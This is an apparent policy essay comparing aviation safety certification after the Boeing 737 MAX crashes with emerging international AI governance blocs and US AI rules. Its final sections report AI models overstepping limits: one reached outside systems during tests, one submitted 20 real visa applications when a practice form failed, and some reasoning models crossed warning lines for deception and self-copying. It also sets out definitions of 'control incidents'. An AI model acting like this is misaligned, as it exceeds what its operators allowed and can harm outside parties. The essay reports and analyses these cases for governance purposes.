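4. Its engineers examine the points they have selected, accept the home authority's findings on the others, and issue a certificate.

The meeting with the manufacturer is the weak point because engineers can select a feature for review only if someone has described it to them properly.

In October 2017, seven months after the FAA certified the 737 MAX, the two sides revised their procedures to allow more approvals without technical review. The FAA (2017) said the change would allow them "even greater reliance" on each other's competence.

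### What MCAS did

Boeing based the MAX on the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward, and they tended to push the nose up at steep angles. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s. Similar handling also let airlines move their pilots to the new aircraft with little training.

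MCAS was a piece of flight-control software that worked like this.

1. A vane on the side of the aircraft measured the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.
2. If the angle was too steep while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.
3. The pilot could reverse this with a switch on the control wheel. If the vane still showed too steep an angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

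The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with a faulty reading from that vane. The captain countered MCAS more than twenty times, but the aircraft crashed about twelve minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, again after a false reading, killing 157 people.

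Boeing first designed MCAS for a rare high-speed turn, in which it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended the software to low speeds, where it could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees at a time. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the safety analyses had not been consistently updated to reflect this change. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA group that set training requirements was not fully aware of the software.

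### Who checked it

The FAA has long allowed manufacturers' employees to do certification work on its behalf. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. About 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work.

The FAA invited experts from NASA and nine foreign authorities, including those of China and the EU, to join its own in the Joint Authorities Technical Review. They did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use, but found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. Some FAA engineers had limited experience with important parts of the aircraft, and there were signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees acting for the FAA.

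The reviewers also questioned the approach of checking a design against a list of rules. A complex system can meet every rule and still be unsafe, because the rules do not cover every way its parts might interact. Under the rule for modified aircraft, Boeing had to show that the changed parts complied, but it did not have to analyze how all the changes worked together.

EASA validated the MAX on March 27, 2017, 19 days after the FAA certified it. EASA's engineers had noticed that in some conditions the pilots' electric switches could not adjust the stabilizer far enough, so pilots had to turn a wheel by hand. EASA accepted this on the understanding that training would cover it. Two years later, the Ethiopian crew switched off the electric controls and apparently could not turn the wheel against the force of the air. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, later said that the agency had left MCAS to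 the FAA because nobody had presented it as critical to safety. Brazil's regulator did better in one respect by listing MCAS among the changes that pilots had to learn about.

In 2017, an airline buying the 737 MAX could have pointed to approvals from the United States, Europe, Canada and China. On MCAS, these gave little more assurance than a single approval, because they all depended on Boeing's description of the system. This resembles crowding out, since no American official had to press EASA to leave MCAS unexamined. But EASA had its own engineers to put to work after the crashes, while Indonesia and Ethiopia had no comparable staff. EASA had kept those engineers mainly because it certifies Airbus aircraft.

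### The groundings

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with a runaway stabilizer, and regulators elsewhere followed its lead. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The public learned of the estimate a year later, at a congressional hearing.

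Regulators had usually waited for the FAA to act, but after the second MAX crash several grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. China and Indonesia grounded it on March 11, 2019, the day after the crash. EASA, Britain, Australia and Singapore followed on March 12. That evening, the FAA's acting head said that its review gave no basis for a grounding. Canada closed its airspace to the MAX on the morning of March 13, citing satellite data that suggested similarities between the two flights that had crashed, and the FAA grounded the aircraft that afternoon.

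China was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a rival airliner, so safety may not have been its only motive. The others had less to gain. They also had some evidence, even before investigators had read the flight recorders. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The MAX had made roughly half a million flights. At the worse of those rates, one would expect 0.2 fatal crashes, and the chance of two or more is:

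1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2) ≈ 1.8%

That is a good reason to ground the model for a few weeks. It does not prove a fault, since a coincidence of this kind will eventually happen to some model of aircraft.

Small regulators could ground the aircraft because doing so takes little expertise, but deciding that it is safe again takes a great deal. The FAA lifted its grounding order after 20 months. Boeing had to make MCAS compare readings from both angle-of-attack vanes, activate only once each time the angle became too steep, and never push the nose down harder than a pilot could pull it back up. Pilots also had to train in a simulator.

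EASA told the FAA in April 2019 that it would approve the design changes itself and carry out a broader review of the flight controls. Its own test pilots also flew the aircraft in September 2020. Other authorities set different dates and conditions.

| Authority | Grounded the MAX | Cleared it | Conditions beyond the FAA's |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | March 11, 2019 | December 2, 2021 | Clear conclusions from the accident investigations; airlines resumed passenger flights in January 2023 |
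| EASA | March 12, 2019 | January 27, 2021 | Pilots may silence a false stall warning; no autopilot on certain precision approaches |
| Canada | March 13, 2019 | January 20, 2021 | Pilots may silence a false stall warning; extra training |
| Brazil | March 13, 2019 | November 25, 2020 | None of substance |
| FAA | March 13, 2019 | November 18, 2020 | |

EASA also got Boeing to agree to develop another source of angle-of-attack data, so that the aircraft would not depend on only two vanes. In December 2022 Congress required Boeing to add this source to the whole MAX fleet, along with a way to shut off false stall warnings. The United States thus adopted standards that came from its partners, which would have been unlikely if EASA and Canada had simply accepted the FAA's decision in 2020.

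### What independent checking costs

Ky told the European Parliament in January 2021 that EASA would examine American designs more closely and make its own safety assessments. EASA soon raised questions about the flight controls of Boeing's next large airliner, the 777X. Also in January, Boeing postponed the first delivery to late 2023 and took a charge of $6.5 billion on the program, partly because it expected regulators around the world to ask for more before certifying the plane. Congress had just passed a law that tightened the FAA's control over the company employees who act on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

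Reviewing an aircraft's safety requires scarce specialists. The FAA estimated that its staff spent about 60,000 hours on the MAX's return to service, equivalent to more than 30 people working for a year. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's 28 members, not counting its chair, met for a total of four weeks, so the meetings alone took more than two working years of expert time. The team still could not judge whether the design was suitable for maintenance crews, because none of its members had the relevant expertise.

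No regulator has the resources to review every product this closely. EASA and the FAA are still looking for work they can skip, and in March 2026 EASA published new arrangements with the FAA for validating low-risk products.

### The threat against Canadian aircraft

Canada's regulator also became more cautious after the MAX, which brought it into conflict with Washington in 2026. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, told The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026) that Canada had essentially rubber-stamped the MAX and now went through American aircraft "like a fine-tooth comb". Retirements and staff transfers slowed the process further. The FAA certified Gulfstream's G500 business jet in 2018, but by January 2026 Canada had not approved it or three newer models.

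The dispute was about ice in the fuel system. The FAA had granted an exemption that let Gulfstream certify its G700 and G800 jets before resolving the icing question. The company had until the end of 2026 to prove that the fuel system worked properly in icing conditions, according to Reynolds (2026), in *Canada approves latest Gulfstream business jets after Trump tariff threat*. Transport Canada hesitated to approve the jets on those terms.

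On January 29, 2026, President Trump said the United States would decertify Bombardier's Global Express jets and all other Canadian-made aircraft, and impose a 50% tariff, until Canada approved the Gulfstreams. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Threatens Canada With More Tariffs Over Jet Snag* (2026) described the threat as covering new aircraft. If it had covered those already in service, it would have affected 5,425 aircraft on the American register, according to *Trump says US decertifying Bombardier Global Express until Canada certifies Gulfstream* (2026). The FAA is responsible for decertification, and nobody had alleged a safety problem with the Canadian aircraft.

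Canada approved the G500 and G600 on February 15 and the G700 and G800 on February 23, about ten months before Gulfstream's deadline to satisfy the FAA. Transport Minister Steven MacKinnon denied that political pressure had influenced the approvals. Gradek believes the threat changed the regulator's position.

MacKinnon's account has some merit. EASA had certified the G800 in April 2025, so the Americans were not alone in accepting it, and Canadian engineers may have been close to finishing. But Canada approved four models within 25 days of the threat, after one of them had waited more than seven years. The transport department had also said it wanted to protect safety "while maintaining market access on both sides of the border", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat* (2026). The threat probably at least hastened the decision. If so,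 it suppressed the kind of independent safety review that Canada had learned from the MAX to carry out.

Trump renewed the threat on September 7, after trade talks with Canada had collapsed, and wrote that Bombardier could no longer sell in the United States. The FAA took no action. Three aviation lawyers could not identify an immediate way to block deliveries, according to Fliegerfaust's *Can Washington exclude a Canadian aircraft manufacturer from the United States*, although one lawyer's client had asked whether a purchase was in danger. Trump dropped the threat in October. *Trump drops threats against Canadian jet maker Bombardier, citing US jobs* (Shepardson and Lampert, 2026) reported that Bombardier employs 1,500 people in Wichita, Kansas, and that a Republican senator from the state was facing a tough re-election. Gulfstream got its approvals even though the United States never decertified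 any aircraft.

### What carries over to AI

Regulators who test AI models could easily repeat EASA's mistake. A government that receives only a developer's summary, or another government's results, will look for the dangers that somebody has already described. That description may also be out of date. Boeing strengthened MCAS during certification, and an AI developer can likewise retrain a model or give it new tools after outsiders have tested it.

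Aviation also suggests that allies with a domestic industry will be better able to check safety for themselves. Regulators in Europe, Canada and Brazil had capable engineers largely because they had aircraft manufacturers to regulate. Few American allies have a company that builds frontier models, so most would have to pay for testers without a domestic developer to regulate, as Britain has done with its AI Security Institute (AISI).

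Other features of aviation have no good equivalent in AI. Aircraft regulators largely agree on how to test a design and what counts as a pass. For example, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can yet be nearly that precise about the chance that an AI model will help someone build a weapon, so two competent testers could disagree without either having made a mistake.

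Aviation authorities also have the legal power to stop an aircraft from flying. Governments set up AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, to test models and advise, but gave them no power to license models. Even a government with licensing power could not recall a model once its developer had published the weights.

Aviation's accident record may be the hardest feature to replace for AI. China and EASA could act within two days of the second crash because everyone knew that two nearly new aircraft of the same type had crashed and roughly how many flights the type had made. If an AI model contributes to a cyberattack or a laboratory accident, the victims may not know that anyone used a model, and outsiders seldom know how often people have used the model safely.

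## What Pax Silica and WAICO ask of their members

The governments in the two new AI blocs, Pax Silica and WAICO, do not appear to have promised each other that they will investigate AI accidents and share what they find. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, the founding text of the American-led coalition, does not commit its signatories to test AI models or report accidents. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), an account of WAICO's founding treaty by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists no such duties either. In aviation, by contrast, the Chicago Convention of 1944 and its annexes have governments investigate airliner crashes and share their findings with the countries that built and operated the aircraft.

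Pax Silica's members have issued three joint texts so far, and WAICO's have signed one treaty.

| | Pax Silica Declaration (December 2025) | AI Opportunity statement (June 2026) | San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | WAICO agreement (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Signers** | Six or seven at first, 22 by late June | 35 | 10 | 29 at first, 38 by November |
| **Main promise** | Cooperate on supply chains and investment | Favor regulation that helps innovation | Protect key technology and infrastructure | Found a body for AI cooperation and governance |
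| **Binding?** | No | No | No | Yes, as a treaty, once in force for members that approve it |
| **Testing** | Nothing | Companies should be able to test their products; no safety tests | None reported | None reported |
| **Incidents** | Nothing | Nothing | No duty to report AI accidents reported | None reported |
| **Misuse** | Nothing specific | Nothing | Covers hostile actors who acquire technology | Only a general aim of safe AI |
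| **Theft** | "Undue access" to sensitive technology | Nothing specific | Covered explicitly | None reported |

### The founding declaration

The State Department launched Pax Silica on December 12, 2025, mainly to make the United States and its partners less dependent on China for the materials and parts needed for AI. *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, an update by Heidlage and Kolluru for clients of the consultancy BowerGroupAsia, reports that Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and Australia signed alongside the United States. It lists Israel as a participant that did not sign, but the State Department counts Israel among the signers. The Netherlands took part without signing, and Taiwan, Canada and the European Union sent observers.

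Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica in January 2026. India followed in February, sooner than Bhandari had thought likely (*India Signs the Pax Silica*, 2026). Ten more countries signed in the week of the June summit (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026), bringing the total to 22 (Jewish Insider, *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*, 2026).

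The declaration is about 500 words long and uses noncommittal verbs, with the governments saying they "believe", "encourage", "seek" and "intend". They want to work together on everything AI requires, from minerals and energy to chips and "frontier foundation models". The models are listed, like the chips, as products to develop with partners. The declaration does not use the words "safety", "risk" or "accident". The governments call "trustworthy systems" essential to their security and prosperity, but they do not explain how anyone would establish that a system is trustworthy.

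A security standard is the closest thing to an obligation in the Pax Silica declaration. The signatories recognize the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" against "undue access, influence, or control" over sensitive technology. Because the policies are "respective," each government keeps its own rules, and no member had to write a new law. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the declaration as a non-binding statement of intent that adds no new semiconductor policy and mainly sends a signal to the rest of the world.

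The Pax Silica declaration omits safety, but that doesn't imply hostility to it, because the declaration is a supply-chain agreement. CoCom had no rules on reactor accidents either, and its members wrote their own. The declaration may matter more for its offer that the governments "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the whole range of AI technology. It doesn't define a trusted partner. Much of the best technology is American, so officials in Washington will largely decide who qualifies, and they could later add conditions that favor safety or work against it.

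### A promise about regulation

The second text comes closer to asking members for less regulation. The State Department issued the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* on June 25, 2026, and 35 countries had signed it by the end of the summit, a figure the UAE Embassy in Washington also gives. Countries did not have to belong to Pax Silica to sign. Bahrain signed although the coalition had not admitted it, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*.

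Under the heading "Promoting Pro-innovation Regulation", the signatories support policies that advance innovation and investment, and they "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment". They want companies and citizens to be able to "test, deploy, and scale" AI systems. This is the only mention of testing, and it refers to a developer's freedom to try out a product. The governments also plan joint research, easier cross-border investment and possibly joint exports of AI technology.

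MLex summarized this as a commitment to "pro-growth policies over strict regulations". That may well be what American officials wanted, but the text does not mention strict regulation or call for the repeal of any law. A government could sign it and still require safety tests, arguing that customers buy more AI when they trust it. South Korea's basic law on AI, in force since January 2026, both promotes the industry and requires the developers of very large models to manage their risks.

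The statement could still suppress safety standards without anyone giving an order. A ministry that wants to require tests before release has to persuade the trade ministry, and both trade officials and American negotiators can now cite a joint promise with the United States. Other governments may sign and keep regulating as before. Such mock compliance with a deregulatory promise would protect existing safety rules.

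At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the American delegation presented "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Taken literally, sovereignty would leave India or Britain free to regulate AI more strictly than the United States does. But four months later, the United States was asking its partners to promise a particular kind of regulation.

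### The San Francisco Declaration

On November 15, 2026, ten governments signed a more specific text at a retreat in San Francisco. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) quotes the State Department as saying the coalition now has "a common baseline and a path to act on it".

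The baseline consists of two definitions. "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software, materials and know-how that could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage if stolen or illicitly transferred. "Critical infrastructure" covers ports, power grids, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories worry about disruption, hostile control and data leaks. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, sums up the aim as combating "unauthorised transfer or misuse".

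In its announcement, the State Department calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. The reported provisions deal with who might steal it or cut off its supplies. None deals with a system that its own developers cannot control, or with a paying customer who uses it to plan an attack. Protection against theft also helps safety somewhat, but these governments defined harm mainly as what a rival could do.

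The declaration proposes five working groups, two of which could affect safety standards. One will discuss "pro-innovation policy frameworks", where members might agree on how far to limit testing requirements. Another will cover security and resilience, which officials could interpret broadly enough to include shared tests of what a model can do. The declaration creates no treaty obligations, as Radar Digital noted in *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), so either outcome would require further decisions.

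Fewer than half of Pax Silica's members signed the declaration in San Francisco, while the much vaguer June statement attracted 35 countries. Governments seem more willing to sign texts that require less of them, although the State Department called the meeting a "Founders Retreat" and others may sign later. 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》，美方试图借此减少对华供应链依赖* (2026), a machine-written summary on a Chinese financial news site, said that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days. On November 25, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still described the signatories as the United States and nine others.

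Funding is another way to put a declaration into practice, but the sums so far are small. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent. In 1949, as CoCom was taking shape, American aid to Western Europe was about 25 times the amount planned for the fund, even before adjusting for inflation.

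The department has also proposed spending up to $50 million on a "Silicon Highway", a system for checking cargo that would start in Panama. It would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to identify suspicious ones and speed qualifying cargo through customs. The department left bidders to propose the technical standard. If the system works, exporters in other countries may adopt the winning method to move their goods faster. The United States would then have spread a security standard without a binding agreement.

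### The draft letter of August 2026

None of the American-led texts is reported to forbid members from joining a Chinese organization, and the first two clearly do not. In August 2026 American officials were considering adding that condition. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* recounts an August 14 Reuters report that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement. The drafters warned against "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own" and wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". They did not name China, but an unnamed American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways".

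The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it or whether the wording would change first. The department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". The report therefore shows what some officials wanted to demand, but not whether any government received the demand or obeyed it.

Kazakhstan had prompted the letter. It joined Pax Silica in June as its first Central Asian member and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Reuters knew of no other country that had joined both. Kazakhstan has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need, and the United States wants a supply of them that China cannot cut off.

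Washington has tried to keep allies out of a Chinese-led institution before, when it urged them not to join China's new Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Britain applied anyway in March 2015, and Germany, France, Australia and South Korea followed, while Japan stayed out. The United States did not punish the allies that joined. Western members helped persuade the bank to adopt environmental and social rules similar to the World Bank's, so membership gave them some influence over its standards.

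The United States is in a stronger position this time, because it controls advanced chips that members of both blocs want, whereas countries that joined the bank put nothing comparable at risk. But a threat might also drive members away. The China analyst Rui Ma, quoted in The Next Web, argued that the letter could do Washington more harm than good by making China look like the more open partner.

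### What WAICO's founders agreed

China proposed WAICO in July 2025 at its annual AI conference in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement there on July 16, 2026. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on July 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

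WAICO has a firmer legal form than Pax Silica. Its agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai, and governments have to approve it under their own procedures. In November, China became the first of the then 38 founding members to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organization was not yet fully operational. Its members have therefore agreed only to found a body that might write rules.

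Safety is one of WAICO's stated aims. Xinhua reports that the organization is to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists safe and ethical AI among WAICO's objectives, along with wider access to AI technology and services. Chinese officials have put more weight on access. EconoTimes reports that they expect the organization to concentrate on practical partnerships and building capacity in poorer countries. Neither the RCC nor EconoTimes describes a safety test, a threshold for dangerous capabilities or a procedure for reporting accidents.

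Xinhua's report also leaves out how members will vote and who will pay, which may determine how much China can impose. If decisions need consensus, Brazil or Indonesia could block a standard, as CoCom's members could. A majority vote would give China no formal advantage over Togo. Voting shares based on contributions could give China a large advantage, as they do at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where its share of about 26% is enough to block the most important decisions. China would probably provide most of WAICO's money in any case. It pays about 20% of the United Nations' regular budget, compared with roughly 2% for Russia and 1.4% for Brazil, and WAICO's other founders pay even less.

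These accounts don't mention any Chinese law or technical standard that members must adopt. But when the organization was still a proposal, the Chinese diplomat Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The drafters could start from China's own rules, which combine safety with censorship.

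The main Chinese standard for public chatbots, in force since November 2025, lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". It also covers discrimination, privacy and the reliability of answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Under the standard, developers keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of each sample of answers must be acceptable. Another government could borrow this method and write its own questions. If it borrowed the questions too, it would be testing whether a model avoids subjects Beijing considers sensitive.

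Chinese influence may spread faster through products, as American reactor rules spread with Westinghouse reactors. President Xi presented China's open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, as the alternative to American technology. A ministry that builds its services on such a model inherits the developer's decisions about what the model will refuse to do, although it can change them. The ministry also needs its own testers, because the developer cannot see how anyone uses a downloaded model.

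### What Chinese testers could share

If WAICO's members wanted help with safety, the obvious Chinese partner would be the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its founders introduced it around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It has no large laboratory and is a network of existing organizations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research institute under the industry ministry. In a 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest concluded that the association's main job was to represent China in international discussions, and that it had no clear mandate to test models domestically.

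WAICO's members have methods to share. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published a framework for managing severe risks from frontier models.

1. Developers identify outcomes they must never allow, such as a model giving decisive help to someone making a biological weapon. These are "red lines".
2. For each one, they define a "yellow line", an early warning that the model is acquiring the necessary abilities.
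3. Testers measure the model against both lines.
4. A model below the yellow line can go into routine use with monitoring. One above it needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, the developer suspends its development or deployment.

The laboratory used the framework to test leading models of the time, both Chinese and foreign. None crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and the researchers could not rule out that they had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. Some reasoning models also crossed the yellow line for deception or for copying themselves. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

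A country such as Laos, which has no frontier developer and few specialists, could use a method like this to decide which models to allow in public services. It would still depend on Chinese experts to run the difficult tests, so it might defer to Beijing much as Indonesia's aviation regulator deferred to the FAA. Some results would also be risky to share with 38 governments, because a detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen is partly a guide to making one. Chinese testers could more safely share their general methods, warn about particular models and train foreign officials.

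China's government has endorsed this kind of sharing in principle. Its 2025 action plan on global AI governance called on countries to build systems for testing AI risks and to exchange information about threats. WAICO could do both without asking its members to adopt Chinese law, but the available accounts of its agreement describe no role for the association.

### Inferences about each bloc

Critics on each side describe the other bloc as more coercive than its texts are. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to the San Francisco Declaration by criticizing closed, exclusive circles in AI. Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain". The declaration does not ban any trade. Any blockade comes from American export law, which predates Pax Silica and also applies to countries that never joined.

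WAICO's founders committed themselves to the UN Charter, and Ma offered membership to any willing government, so the text alone does not support the description, common among Western commentators, of WAICO as a tool for Chinese dominance. Suspicion is still reasonable, because Beijing proposed the organization, hosts it and will probably pay for much of it. Pax Silica's declaration sounds equally cooperative, but Washington has power over the group's members that does not appear in the text.

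The blocs differ more in how they could add demands later. WAICO will have a permanent organization that can draft standards and spread them through training and aid, but apart from some minerals and equipment, China has fewer technologies that members cannot replace. Pax Silica has little organization of its own, but its leader can change the terms by refusing an export licence, without a vote by the other members.

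American demands with real consequences have so far come in agreements with one country at a time. In May 2025, for example, the United Arab Emirates promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones as part of a partnership that could give it access to advanced chips. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) describes officials still working on that partnership at the June summit. Drezner found the same country-by-country pattern in drug patents.

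### Does a rival bloc give members more room?

In the model with a rival supplier, a member can keep its own rule if the rival's technology is nearly as good as the leader's. WAICO membership helps only if China is also willing to sell or share the technology the member would lose, without demanding that it give up the rule.

The European Union has the most room to bargain, and little of that comes from WAICO. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration for the EU in June, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). EU law already required developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. Those duties go well beyond anything in the declaration, and signing it did not oblige the EU to weaken them. The EU can bargain because American companies want its customers and chipmakers everywhere need ASML's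 machines.

Singapore depends more on staying useful to both sides. It signed the first Pax Silica declaration and the San Francisco one, and it has its own AI safety institute. In 2025 it brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research. Signing the declarations did not exempt it from the American chip rule of November 2026. It faces the same licence requirement as Brazil and Indonesia, two founders of WAICO, so membership of either bloc seems to have made little difference to how the rule treats these countries.

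Kazakhstan is the best test because it belongs to both blocs. It has minerals that the United States wants and a long border with China. Its AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires labels on AI-generated material. In late 2025 it also announced a deal worth up to $2 billion for Nvidia chips. By joining both blocs, it could hope to get American chips and Chinese models without giving up its law. Its double membership shows that a country can hedge between suppliers, but neither bloc is known to have asked it to change its law, so it is unclear whether hedging protects a safety rule. The draft letter suggests that American officials saw the hedge as a loss of leverage. If they make Kazakhstan choose between the blocs, it will have fewer options than it had in July.

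Beijing could also reduce members' room to refuse Washington. The Next Web cites a Reuters report from July that the Chinese government was considering limits on foreign access to its leading models. If it imposed them, members could keep the open models they had already downloaded, but these would fall behind, and each new American release would make refusing harder.

A government can also use its leeway to have no safety rules. Before it joined WAICO, Vietnam passed a law that sorts AI systems by risk, and the organization may help it keep and enforce that law. Other members have no such law, and a leader competing for their loyalty has little reason to insist on one, just as Washington stopped insisting on stricter nuclear inspections in Saudi Arabia.

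## American AI rules at home and American pressure on allied laws

A leading state can hardly press its partners to adopt a safety rule it lacks, and the United States has few federal rules on AI safety. President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. Since then, federal officials have mostly asked developers to cooperate, while California, New York and Illinois have passed binding laws.

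The administration set out its approach in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, officials planned to remove regulations and to consider a state's attitude to AI when awarding federal money. They also wanted more evaluations, more research into how models work and stronger biosecurity. Officials therefore took dangerous capabilities seriously but gave developers no new duty to test for them.

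### Early access to new models

By the spring of 2026, models had become good enough at hacking to worry the White House. A draft executive order would have given the government 90 days to examine the most capable ones before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Industry figures, including Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, objected, and Trump canceled the signing planned for May 21. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (PBS's *Trump signs executive order*).

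The order he signed on June 2 cut the period to 30 days. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes the procedure.

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides how much hacking ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The tests behind the decision are classified.
2. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies.
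3. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.
4. The developers and the government choose those partners together, so that hospitals or power companies, for example, can fix weaknesses in their systems early.

Developers can decline to take part, and the text denies officials the authority to turn the scheme into a licensing requirement. The White House also said on social media that it was not overseeing models (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). According to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), officials went through the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August.

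The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model would not qualify for being able to help a novice make a pathogen. Allies would also find the scheme hard to copy, because the threshold is classified and they cannot apply it unless Washington shares it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Over the summer Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI.

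The six AI companies that signed the accord agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities during training and deployment, and to keep them from unintentionally hacking into systems. An internal team is to check that these controls work, an outside auditor is to assess them, and a committee of independent board members is to oversee the process. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Still, unlike Pax Silica's joint texts, it directly addresses models that escape their developers' control.

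Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first demand followed an incident with an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 applications between May and August. On October 9, after Anthropic reported this, the task force declared that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. Its leaders called this "not optional" but named no penalty, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

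The charter that the task force adopted on October 15 gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Members commissioned a report on AI risks but discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. They define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent, without instructions to do so, takes significant actions that defeat the limits its operator has set. The visa applications look like a clear example. An attack in which an outsider tricks the model does not count, because the model is then following someone's orders. The agencies also ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and share near-misses. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report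 Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that a shared vocabulary has to come before policy. These definitions may also be the easiest part of American policy for other governments to adopt, since they can do so without waiting for Washington to enforce anything.

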